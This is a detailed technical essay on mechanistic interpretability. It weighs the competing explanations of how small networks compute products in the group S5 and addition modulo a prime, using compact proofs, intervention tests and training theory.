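Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) first published their proofs for the group networks in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They wrote that their reading improves on the earlier ones because it gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds. This counts a failed proof against the reading behind it. They are more careful in the discussion at the end of the paper, where they call a tight bound strong evidence for a reading but say that a poor or vacuous bound isn't strong evidence against one. They add that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step, and that some of the coset verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

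A calculation with invented numbers shows where this asymmetry comes from. Suppose a correct reading leads to a useful bound half the time, because proofs are hard to write, and a wrong reading does so only one time in fifty, because the verifier checks it against the weights. A useful bound then multiplies the odds that the reading is correct by 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25, while a vacuous one multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.98, or about a half. Someone who was 50% confident in the reading would rise to 96% after a useful bound, but fall only to 34% after a vacuous one.

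How much a failure counts against a reading therefore depends on how likely someone was to find a good proof if the reading was correct. Good proofs are easy to miss, since the mean+diff trick doubled the bound for a single reading. A vacuous bound would be stronger evidence against a reading if several groups had tried hard to improve it, but Wu and colleagues describe only one verifier for the coset reading and none for the representation reading.

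### The missing representation verifier

The researchers write in the abstract that they could not get useful bounds "using only explanations from previous works", which sounds as if they had tested both earlier readings. They object to the representation reading because Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step as a black box. A proof is still possible, though longer, because a verifier can compute the black box's output for every input pair and use the reading for everything else.

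According to the representation reading, the output weights of a neuron for the standard irrep have the form uᵢ(z) = tr[ρ(z)Cᵢ], where Cᵢ is a 4 × 4 matrix. If hᵢ is the neuron's output for a given input pair, these neurons together add tr[ρ(z)M] to the logit of z, where

M = Σ hᵢCᵢ.

If the reading is right, M is a multiple of the matrix for the inverse of x ⋆ y, because that gives the trace score. The verifier would have to go through all 14,400 pairs by brute force, running the hidden layer, computing M and measuring how far M is from the predicted matrix. It could skip computing the 120 logits for each pair, because the trace formula gives their idealized values and an inequality limits the error.

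For a network that uses the standard irrep and the sign, this takes about 30 million multiplications, compared with 7 million for the ρ-set verifier and 221 million for brute force. The saving over brute force shrinks as a network uses more irreps. With all seven, the matrices would have 120 entries in total, and the verifier would take as much work as brute force.

The bound would be useful only if the logits follow the traces closely. For logits built from a four-dimensional irrep, the error on any one answer can be up to four times the typical (root-mean-square) error over all answers. For the 25-neuron circuit from the earlier examples, the best-fitting trace formula gives the right answer a logit of 8 and the closest wrong answers 4, a margin of 4. The typical error is 1.9, so the verifier would have to allow for errors of up to 7.6. Because this exceeds the margin, it would certify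 none of the circuit's answers, although all of them are right.

The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied has logits closer to the traces. They report that its logits have a correlation of 0.767 with the trace of the standard irrep and 0.509 with the sign. In units of the logits' standard deviation, that implies an idealized margin of 2.3 and a typical error of 0.39. The verifier would have to allow for about 1.6, which is less than the margin, so an input pair with errors of typical size would pass. This estimate is rough because errors will be larger on some pairs and the verifier must also allow for small errors in the weights. But it suggests that the representation reading could have given a useful bound on the network for which Chughtai and colleagues proposed it.

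Such a bound still wouldn't show that the neurons multiply matrices. The verifier would confirm that M is approximately right, but a network made of coset detectors could also pass. Even a tight bound supports only those of a reading's claims that the proof uses.

### What the coset verifier added

Stander and colleagues describe the neurons' input weights in detail but say much less about the output weights. They report that the network uses its detectors almost exactly as a code that identifies each permutation. They don't claim that a neuron gives the same output weight to every answer outside its set, or that the bias is zero. They describe the network without a bias, although Wu and colleagues say the networks they trained had one.

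Wu and colleagues added both assumptions because the published reading doesn't imply that the right answer wins. The additions can't make the bound exceed the true accuracy, but wherever they are false, they increase the distance between the idealized model and the real network. The 0% therefore results from the additions as well as the reading. Still, there is a good argument for expecting the coset reading to cover the output weights, because Stander and colleagues write that they "completely reverse engineer" the network, and a complete account must include the output weights and the bias.

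The treatment of the bias was unnecessarily harsh. A verifier can read the bias from the network, and copying its 120 numbers into the idealized model would take almost no computation and leave no error in the bias. Wu and colleagues instead set the idealized bias to zero. When they trained networks without a bias, the sign pattern moved into the output weights.

The 25-neuron circuit shows why that didn't help. Its neurons' outputs add up to 40 for every input pair. If training raises every output weight by a small amount δ for even answers and lowers it by δ for odd ones, each logit changes by 40δ, just as if a bias of that size had been added. The idealized model averages the δ away, so the verifier has to count it as an error.

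Retraining moved the pattern to a part of the network where the verifier handles it less well. With an ordinary bias of size b, the verifier would allow for an error of b in a wrong answer's logit. After retraining, it has to use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which raises the allowance to about 1.6b in this example.

### A less pessimistic coset verifier

The assumption that most weakens the coset verifier's bound is that each set's neurons always respond as weakly as they ever do outside their set. The coset reading doesn't require this assumption. The verifier already computes every neuron's real output for every input pair when it bounds the distance, so it could use those outputs for the margin too.

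Take the 25 sets of permutations that send one number to another. For a given input pair, let T(j, k) be the total penalty from the neurons that detect "j to k", meaning each neuron's output times the gap between its output weights outside and inside the set. If every neuron has one output weight inside its set and one outside, then

logit of z = constant − [T(1, z(1)) + T(2, z(2)) + … + T(5, z(5))],

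where z(j) is the number to which z sends j. Each answer takes five additions instead of 128 multiplications. The verifier could also add the bias and a term for the sign neurons. Including the allowance for errors in the output weights, the whole calculation takes about 14 million operations.

On the 25-neuron circuit, this verifier would find the correct margin of 2 for every pair and return a bound of 100% instead of 0%. It also doesn't need the neurons to share a vector a, or every pair of vectors to have a neuron, so it might certify some of the networks on which the ρ-set verifier fails.

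The computation this verifier needs grows with the cube of the group's size, so it would need more than the ρ-set verifier on larger groups. It wouldn't work for neurons that use the sign-standard irrep, because their output weights differ outside the set. It takes the neurons' outputs as they are, so it also wouldn't test the coset reading's claims about the input weights. On trained networks, the bound would depend on how close each neuron's output weights are to just two values.

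### Who chose the encodings and the networks

Wu and colleagues put unequal effort into encoding the two readings. They kept the best of several encodings for the ρ-set reading, but chose the subgroups for the coset reading only once, with a fixed threshold of 1%.

The repeated runs are less of an advantage than they may seem, because clustering can fail by chance and succeed on the next attempt, while a fixed rule for choosing subgroups gives the same answer every time. Varying the threshold could have given the coset reading a similar advantage. Leaving 1% of the variance within cosets allows typical errors of 10% of the weights' standard deviation, or about 0.28 per weight for the example weights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The errors of many neurons add up, and the margin is only 2. A stricter threshold would select smaller subgroups with smaller errors.

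They also ran the verifiers on networks they had trained themselves, which differed from those that Stander and colleagues studied:

| | Stander and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| S5 networks in the main experiment | 128 | 100 |
| Passes through the training data | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| Typical loss | 0.000002 | about 0.03, for networks that fit the ρ-set reading |

Wu and colleagues chose optimizer settings that make networks learn the task about ten times faster, and they noticed no significant difference in the finished networks. The large gap in loss is still a reason to run the coset verifier on the original networks. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron whose weights became much more regular late in training. Between 100,000 and 130,000 steps, the share of the variation in its left weights that was within cosets fell from about half to almost none. If longer training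 generally makes the weights more regular, the coset verifier would have smaller errors to allow for in the original networks.

The people who proposed the ρ-set reading also wrote both verifiers. Wu trained all the networks and designed, programmed and ran the proofs, with advice on proof strategies from Gross, who had helped to invent the method. None of the four had worked on either earlier reading. Chan co-wrote the representation reading and the paper that introduced compact proofs, but not the group-network proofs. Stander and colleagues, by contrast, discussed their project with Chughtai while working on it, and they thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

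This arrangement can favor one side without any bad faith. When a proof from the ρ-set reading failed, Wu and colleagues could inspect the network, learn which of their claims were false and state the reading more precisely. The coset reading stayed as Stander and colleagues had published it, apart from the assumptions Wu and colleagues added.

The results for the ρ-set reading also depend on which networks count as exceptions. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues judged that 38% of the S5 networks didn't fit their reading, and the average bound for the rest was 82.3%. In the final version, the exceptions rose to 45% and the average for the rest rose to 91.7%. The average over all networks hardly changed, from 51.0% to 50.4%, and the share with a bound of at least 95% was 45% both times. The higher average for the networks that fit therefore came from excluding more networks.

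### The change of title

The final version appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, with a more cautious title and abstract. "Unifying and Verifying" in the title became "Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding". In the first abstract, Wu and colleagues wrote that the new description "unifies" the earlier explanations, but in the final one they call it a step towards unifying them. They also first described a compact proof as a measure of "model understanding", and now say it measures how faithfully and concisely they explain the network's internals.

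Neither abstract includes a reason for these changes, but the weaker wording fits the evidence better because the ρ-set reading covers only about half of the S5 networks and involves no matrix multiplication. The sentence about failing to get useful bounds from previous explanations is unchanged.

### What a fairer contest would need

The most obvious improvement is to have each reading's proponents write its verifier, with the same limit on computation and the same freedom to retry encodings. They should run the verifiers on the networks from all three studies and count every network in the average. The teams should also share proof techniques, such as a better inequality for bounding the distance, before anyone compares the bounds.

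Each verifier should first have to certify a small network built by hand to follow the reading exactly. The coset verifier would have failed this control on the 25-neuron circuit, which would have exposed the problem with its worst-case assumptions before anyone ran it on a trained network. Opponents should also check the verifiers for soundness, since the published formula for the coset margin contains a mistake.

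One problem with letting proponents write the verifiers is that they will want to repair their readings along the way. If Stander and colleagues specified the output weights and required all neurons in a circuit to share the same a, they would arrive at the ρ-set reading for the standard irrep. Each team would therefore have to write down its claims about every part of the network, including the output weights and the bias, before seeing the test networks.

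## Do other kinds of evidence favour the same reading?

Stander and colleagues tested the coset reading with *causal interventions* rather than proofs. They changed something inside a trained network and checked whether its output changed as the reading predicts. Wu and colleagues later repeated these tests on networks for which the coset reading can't be true.

### Four kinds of intervention

Stander and colleagues made the same changes to all 128 of their S5 networks.

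Each of the network's two inputs has its own embedding and its own linear layer, which combines the embedding's numbers into the left or right weights. In the first change, Stander and colleagues swapped the two embeddings. They expected this to ruin the network, because one embedding encodes right cosets and the other left cosets.

The next test was to flip the signs of the weights. A coset detector depends on whether its two weights cancel, so flipping both signs should do no harm, but flipping only one should do severe harm because weights that used to cancel would now add up.

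The researchers also replaced ReLU with the absolute value. This should improve the network, because a ReLU detector gives no output for about half of the cases outside its set, whereas an absolute-value detector gives an output for all of them.

Finally, they added random noise to the neurons' sums. Because a detector must be off when its sum is zero, they expected noise that raises the sums on average to do more damage than noise that lowers them.

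All of these predictions came true.

### The same tests on addition modulo 53

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 52 and subtracting 53 if the sum is above 52. These numbers form a group. The size of a subgroup always divides the size of its group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. Each coset of {0} is a single number, and the only coset of the whole group is the group itself, so there is no partial information for a coset detector to pick up.

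| Change | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Mod 53 accuracy | Mod 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Flip left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.075 |
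| Noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.83 |
| Noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

In the noise rows, the first number is the mean and the second is the variance. Wu and colleagues print the last condition as N(1, −1), but a variance can't be negative. They give the same S5 figures for it as Stander and colleagues give for N(−1, 1), so they must have reversed the two numbers.

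The modulo-53 networks had less training and a much higher loss to begin with, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. But the directions of the effects agree for every prediction that Stander and colleagues made.

### Why the tests couldn't tell the readings apart

Swapping the embeddings sends each one through a layer trained for the other. That would disrupt almost any network with two separate embeddings, and the losses are close to those of random guessing (4.8 for S5 and 4.0 for addition modulo 53). Swapping all the left and right weights would have been a cleaner change but no more informative, because the network would then compute y ⋆ x. Whatever algorithms they used, a perfect S5 network would be right only on the 5.8% of pairs for which the order doesn't matter, and a perfect modulo-53 network would stay perfect.

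The representation reading predicts the results of the sign flips at least as well as the coset reading does. Flipping the signs of two matrices leaves their product unchanged. Flipping one negates the product and every trace, so the right answer falls from the highest score to the lowest. This fits the measured accuracy of 0% and loss of about 22, both worse than guessing. The ρ-set reading makes nearly the same prediction. In the 25-neuron circuit, flipping one sign gives the right answer the lowest score, tied with some wrong answers.

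Stander and colleagues thought the absolute-value test was different, calling the improvement a "very strange property" that the representation reading doesn't predict. Wu and colleagues point out that when only the |t|/2 part of each ReLU counts, as in a complete ρ-set circuit, the absolute value just doubles the neurons' contribution to the logits. Doubling every margin roughly squares a small loss. Squaring the original loss of 0.071 gives 0.0050, close to the measured 0.0045. For S5 the square is 3.9 × 10⁻¹², about ten times the measured loss, as expected if about ten wrong answers were tied for second place.

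The representation reading even predicts this doubling for the sign irrep. With absolute values, its formula for multiplying two signs s and t gives 4st instead of 2st. It makes no prediction for larger irreps.

The noise results follow from how ReLU works. It blocks noise whenever the sum is negative, so pushing the sums down also removes much of the noise. For a neuron whose sum is zero, noise with mean 1 causes about eleven times as much variance in the output as noise with mean −1. Any ReLU network with many sums near zero should show this effect.

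These tests could have counted against the coset reading. For example, if flipping both signs had destroyed accuracy, the reading's account of the detectors would have been wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against a reading but weaker evidence for it. Compact proofs, by contrast, can provide stronger evidence for a reading than against it.

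### Tests that might separate them

An intervention is useful when two readings predict different results for it. The coset reading allows a detector to have any five left weights, as long as the right weights cancel them in the correct cases. One could therefore reorder the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on both sides of a neuron, with a separate random order for each of the 25 sets.

After the reordering, the right answer still scores highest on every input pair if every set has a neuron and a sign-flipped partner, as in the coset reading. In the 25-neuron ρ-set circuit, each set has only one neuron, and the reordering destroys the vector a that the neurons share. Ten wrong answers differ from the right one by a single swap. Two detectors should lower the score of each wrong answer, but each detector now has an even chance of being off. Both are off for a quarter of these answers on average,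 so the right answer scores higher than all ten on only about 0.75¹⁰, or 6%, of input pairs. Neither team reports trying the reordering.

*Irreducible representations versus cosets* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a different attempt. Its author trained small transformers on the dihedral and dicyclic groups of 104 elements each. The dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular 52-sided polygon. The two groups have different subgroups, but their irreps have the same traces, so evidence based on traces can't tell the groups apart.

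The author tested whether the network's internal values revealed the product's coset better than the irreps it used would on their own. They did not, with an average difference in accuracy of −0.055 for the dihedral group and −0.044 for the dicyclic group. This is weak evidence against the coset reading, because the author tested only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. The traces determine a group's normal subgroups, so the test covered only structure that the two groups share. It left out the dihedral group's 52 subgroups that each consist of the identity and one reflection, which have no counterpart in the dicyclic group.

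A second test found no statistically significant differences in how the logits depend on the full matrices, beyond their traces. But the dicyclic group was harder to learn. Of the 38 transformers trained on each group, 35 learned the dihedral group, taking about 20,000 passes through the data on average, and 29 learned the dicyclic group, taking about 40,000. In networks with one hidden layer, all six runs for each group succeeded, but the dicyclic group took almost three times as long.

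The ρ-set reading may explain this, if it extends to such groups. A reflection leaves the vectors on its mirror line in place, so the dihedral group can send those vectors to only half as many places. In the irreps where the two groups differ, no element of the dicyclic group does this, so the smallest ρ-sets are twice as large and complete circuits need about four times as many neurons.

### Networks with the largest possible margin

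Researchers have also tried to derive from the mathematics of training which weights a network should learn. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that have no bias and square the sum lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) instead of applying ReLU. Doubling every weight in these networks multiplies every margin by eight, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights. According to an earlier theorem, if training includes a very small penalty on large weights and finds the best possible solution, the network's smallest margin comes close to the largest possible for weights of that size.

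Morwani and colleagues worked out what such a network must look like. They replaced the highest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, which splits the average margin into a separate contribution from each neuron. Each contribution is a sum over irreps, and each term is the product of the irrep's strengths in the neuron's left, right and output weights. If the squared strengths in each set of weights sum to 1, a neuron that uses one irrep contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while a neuron split evenly between two irreps of the same size contributes 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. Specializing in one irrep therefore gives a larger margin for weights of the same overall size.

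In any S5 network with the largest possible margin, each neuron provably uses a single irrep, and every irrep except the trivial one has at least one neuron. In training experiments on S5, squaring networks approached the predicted maximum margin, and each neuron ended up with one irrep.

The first conclusion supports a property that all three readings accept. The second doesn't fit the disputed networks, most of which use only two irreps. The theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons for S5, but those networks have 128. The theorem also measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubed length of each neuron's weight vector, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares.

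### What training does to a single neuron

A network with the largest possible margin is an ideal that training may not reach. He and colleagues instead followed the weights during training, under these assumptions:

- **Activation:** the neurons square their sums, and there is no bias.
- **Initialization:** each neuron's left, right and output weights start in independent, uniformly random directions. Their lengths stay fixed while the directions change, and only afterwards does the network scale up its logits.
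- **Data:** the network trains on the complete multiplication table, in infinitely small steps.
- **Loss:** an approximation replaces the usual loss. It is accurate while all logits are near zero.

He and colleagues proved that training with the approximate loss stays close to real training for any fixed period, provided the logits start small enough. Their main theorem describes where the approximate training ends up after unlimited time.

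With the approximate loss, each neuron trains as if the others didn't exist. Once the average of each set of weights is subtracted, the neuron simply increases

E = average of l(x) · r(y) · u(x ⋆ y) over all input pairs.

An irrep's part of the left weights grows in proportion to the product of its parts in the right and output weights, and its parts in those two matrices grow in the same way. An irrep that starts out larger in all three therefore tends to outgrow the rest. Competition within the winning irrep then reduces each matrix to rank one. Training could also converge to other points, such as an even split between two irreps, but He and colleagues show that this has probability zero from a random start.

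For irreps with real matrices, like those of S5, the result is, apart from scale,

l(x) = v · ρ(x)a,

r(y) = a · ρ(y)w,

u(z) = v · ρ(z)w.

With w = −v′, this is the formula for a single neuron in the ρ-set reading, including the vector a that its left and right weights share. Wu and colleagues had already found the rank-one structure in trained ReLU networks, although He and colleagues present it as new.

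The ρ-sets don't follow from the theorem. E is equally large for all directions of v, w and a, and the random initialization favors none of them, so we would expect the vectors to point in random directions. The elements of S5 would then send each vector to 120 different places, and the neuron wouldn't be constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. But almost all neurons in the trained ReLU networks are constant on such cosets.

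### A squaring network that multiplies matrices

If the vectors do point in random directions, a wide squaring network multiplies matrices, as the representation reading claims. He and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas. Squaring l(x) + r(y) gives l(x)², r(y)² and 2l(x)r(y). The first two terms average out across neurons. For example, reversing w reverses u(z) but leaves l(x)² unchanged, so neurons with opposite w cancel. In the last term, averaging over all directions of a gives

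[v · ρ(x)a] [a · ρ(y)w] → v · ρ(x)ρ(y)w ÷ d,

where d is the dimension of the irrep. This is an entry of the product matrix ρ(x ⋆ y), in suitable coordinates. Multiplying by u(z) and averaging over v and w then gives a multiple of tr ρ(x ⋆ y ⋆ z⁻¹), the score in the representation reading.

The result is different if all neurons share the same a. Averaging over v and w then gives a multiple of

a · ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹)a.

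This score is also highest for the right answer, but the network computes it without forming the product matrix. Squaring networks can therefore solve the task either way, depending on whether their neurons share *a*. The theorem can't explain why neurons would come to share *a*, because its approximation removes any influence neurons have on each other.

Squaring networks also tend to learn different irreps from ReLU networks. In experiments by Morwani and colleagues and by He and colleagues, larger irreps got more neurons. He and colleagues attribute this to the random initialisation, which gives more weight to irreps with more matrix entries. The six-dimensional irrep of S5 has 36 of the 120 entries, yet Chughtai and colleagues never saw it in their 50 ReLU networks. Conclusions about squaring networks may therefore not apply to the networks in dispute.

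In those networks, the vectors that Wu and colleagues measured are evidence against the matrix-product explanation. For the standard irrep, the averaging works only if a varies in all four dimensions, but even in the a-bad networks a varies only within a plane.

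## Did proofs settle the similar dispute over modular addition?

There are two competing explanations, the "clock" and the "pizza", of how small transformers add two numbers a and b modulo a prime p. In both, the network places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 around a circle, so that a and b become two points. The explanations differ in how the network computes the sum from those points.

### The clock and the pizza

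Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, proposed the clock. The network stores the number a as the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number, the *frequency*. It adds the two angles, much as someone adds three hours to ten o'clock and gets one o'clock. Each possible answer c then gets the logit

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct. With one frequency, the answers next to the correct one on the circle score almost as high. Networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the logits, because a wrong answer that comes close on one circle is usually far off on another.

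The clock is the representation reading applied to a simpler group, and Chughtai and colleagues developed their account by generalizing it. Rotation by the angle wa is a representation of addition modulo p, and the trace of a rotation by t is 2cos t. The evidence for the two readings was also similar. In a network trained with p = 113, five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the fitted formula, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

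Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). An attention head can multiply because its attention weights depend on the inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed these weights at a constant value, and the networks still learned to add. Their explanation was that the network averages the two points instead of adding the angles. The average is

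cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction from the center gives half the angle of the sum, except that it may point the opposite way. The hidden layer doubles the angle, which removes this ambiguity, and the logit becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor makes the pizza method weak when two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, but some come close. For p = 59 and k = 1, the factor for 0 and 29 is only 0.027, so all the logits are almost equal.

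Zhong and colleagues tested the formula by reducing a constant-attention network's number embeddings to a single circle. For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the resulting logits, while the clock formula explained 75%. The network was right on 32.8% of inputs with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles compensate for inputs that the others handle poorly. Networks with ordinary attention mostly behaved like the clock algorithm.

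The two readings therefore started out as accounts of different networks, unlike the readings of the S5 networks.

### Neurons as rectangles

Neither account explained how the ReLU layer contributes to the addition. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues object that the earlier teams checked the layer's output only by running it on every input. Chan co-wrote both this paper and the clock paper.

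They studied constant-attention networks with p = 59 and 512 neurons. Apart from some small terms, neuron i adds uᵢ(c) · ReLU[lᵢ(a) + lᵢ(b)] to the logit of c. This is the formula for the group networks, except that both inputs use the same weights. In the trained weights, Yip and colleagues found, up to scale,

lᵢ(a) = cos(wa + φᵢ),

uᵢ(c) = cos(wc + 2φᵢ).

The angle φᵢ is the neuron's *phase*, which differs from neuron to neuron. The output phase is twice the input phase. A sum of two cosines is also a product:

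cos(wa + φᵢ) + cos(wb + φᵢ) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φᵢ).

The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for every neuron with this frequency, so its absolute value can go in front of the whole sum, where it becomes the pizza's weak factor. The rest depends on a and b only through a + b. With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the rest of the sum would be an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), where φ runs from −π to π.

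This follows from substituting θ = φ + w(a + b)/2, which splits the second cosine into a cos 2θ term and a sin 2θ term. The sine term cancels because the ReLU factor has the same value at θ and −θ. That leaves ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), where ⅔ is the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ. A similar relabeling of neurons makes the score of a ρ-set circuit depend on a single permutation.

A real network has a finite number of neurons, about 116 for one of the frequencies in the main network. Each neuron corresponds to a rectangle. The width is the neuron's strength, scaled so that all the widths add up to 2π, and the height is the value of the integrand at the neuron's phase. The rectangles, placed side by side in order of phase, approximate the area under the curve. According to this reading, the hidden layer performs numerical integration.

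### Bounding the error

The rectangles' total area differs from the integral, and Yip and colleagues prove a limit on the difference without running the network. They first split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2, as in the analysis of ρ-set circuits. The integral of the x/2 half is zero, so an error relative to its size would be meaningless. They bound the error only for the other half, whose curve (without the ½) is

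h(φ) = |cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ).

The slope of h is never steeper than 2, whatever a, b and c are. At a distance r from φᵢ, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2r. If the rectangle runs from v to v′ and φᵢ lies between them, the error in its area is at most

(φᵢ − v)² + (v′ − φᵢ)².

For a rectangle of width 0.054 with its phase in the middle, this is 2 × 0.027², or about 0.0015. If φᵢ lies outside its rectangle, which can happen when neurons differ in strength, the limit is the difference between the two squares instead of their sum. (The published formula swaps these two cases. That makes the limit too low for phases inside their rectangles and too high for those outside, so the reported bounds are certain to hold only if the program behind them has the cases the right way round.)

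The last step is to allow for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. This adds at most the rectangle's width times the discrepancy in the angle. Each neuron now has a limit that doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for all 59³ = 205,379 combinations of inputs and answers, in time proportional to the number of neurons.

The main network uses four frequencies:

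| Frequency k | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so always approximating the integral by zero would give an error of 1. All four bounds are below 1, but they are more than ten times the true errors. The proof adds up the worst case for every rectangle, whereas in the network an excess in one place largely cancels a shortfall in another. Yip and colleagues write that they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

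The phases are also spread less evenly than one would expect from the integral. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were placed at random around a circle, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. If the same number of neurons had equal strengths and evenly spaced phases, the rectangles would add at most about 0.2 to the bound, instead of about 0.54.

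Algebra made a large difference here, as it did for the network that finds the largest number. The curve h repeats after half a turn, so folding the circle in half makes every rectangle half as wide. Without this step, the bounds for the four frequencies would be between 0.59 and 0.86.

### The other networks

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, all with perfect accuracy. In 100 of them, each neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, ignoring neurons whose largest component was a constant. The researchers calculated bounds only for these 100. In another 27 networks, fewer than ten neurons had different main frequencies in their input and output weights.

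The 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total. For 295 of these (82%), all the true errors of the integration were below 0.1. The median bound for this group was 0.47 on the relative scale, and the bound was better than always answering zero in 99% of these cases.

The figure of 0.47 was calculated after leaving out a third of the networks and then using brute force to pick the frequencies for which the interpretation was already known to work. Wu and colleagues reported an average over all their S5 networks, including failures, but the modular addition work has no such figure. The relevant structure was also less regular than this selection suggests. Only 78 of the 100 networks had closely doubled phases at all their frequencies, and only 54 passed a test for roughly uniform spacing. That test required the average gap to exceed the standard deviation, which random scatter would come close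 to doing.

### Why this isn't a bound on accuracy

To prove a lower bound on the share of sums that the network gets right, a verifier would have to deal with the x/2 half of the ReLU, the biases and the part of the signal that bypasses the hidden layer, in addition to bounding the integration error. Yip and colleagues leave that to future work.

Even without those terms, the proved bounds would be too loose to certify any answer. When a = b, the weak factor is 1 for every frequency. If the main network's four frequencies were also equally strong, the right answer would lead the answer 19 above it by 2.8 on the scale of the integrals. But the bounds allow an error of about 1.9 in each logit, or 3.7 in their difference, which is more than that lead. Other input pairs only change the frequencies' weights, and no weighting puts the right answer far enough ahead of both the answer 19 above it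 and the answer 3 above it. A proof that bounded differences between logits directly might do better.

### What regression found

The pizza formula should describe the logits of these networks, since they have constant attention. Yip and colleagues tested this by regressing the logits on each formula:

| | Clock formula (R²) | Pizza formula (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| All of the logits | 0.98 | 0.86 |
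| Only the part from the \|x\|/2 half | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The clock formula fits the full logits better, but the pizza formula is the better fit for the half to which the proof applies. The lower figure in each comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the two formulas differ only by the weak factor. With a single frequency, either one would explain about 81% of the variation in the other.

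*Secondary frequencies* account for the switch. Besides its main frequency, a neuron usually has a smaller component at twice that frequency, with a phase of 2φᵢ + π. Through the x/2 half of the ReLU, this component adds a positive multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logits. When a and b are opposite each other, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the addition favors the right answer exactly where the pizza method fails. When a = b, it works against the right answer, which can afford the loss.

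The next table shows the combined factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) if the addition is 0.37 times as strong as the pizza term, a ratio chosen for illustration.

| Angle between a and b | Pizza factor | Addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The total varies much less than the pizza factor, so the logits look more like those of a clock, whose factor is always 1. With this one ratio, the clock formula would explain 98.5% of the variation and the pizza formula 86.4%, both close to the measured values.

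Zhong and colleagues had found the same term a year earlier. They called it an "accompanying pizza" and gave an equivalent formula, but they judged it unimportant because removing all three such circles from their trained network lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Their main test also removed the term, because it reduced the embeddings to one circle and so discarded the circle at twice the frequency. This helps explain why the pizza formula did well on that test but worse on the full logits of Yip and colleagues' network.

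In these networks, the hidden layer works like the pizza algorithm, with a correction that makes the output look like the clock algorithm's. The proof supports this account of the hidden layer, but it wasn't used to rank the two formulas. It also couldn't have revealed the correction, because it covers only the half of the ReLU in which the pizza formula was already nearly exact. Nobody tried to prove a bound from the clock reading for comparison.

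### One algorithm behind both?

Later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

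A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so they define *approximate cosets*, runs of numbers that are neighbors on a neuron's circle. For p = 59 and frequency 12, each step to the next neighbor adds 5, so 49, 54, 0, 5 and 10 form an approximate coset. A neuron is active when the answer lies in such a run, and neurons with other frequencies narrow down the answer further.

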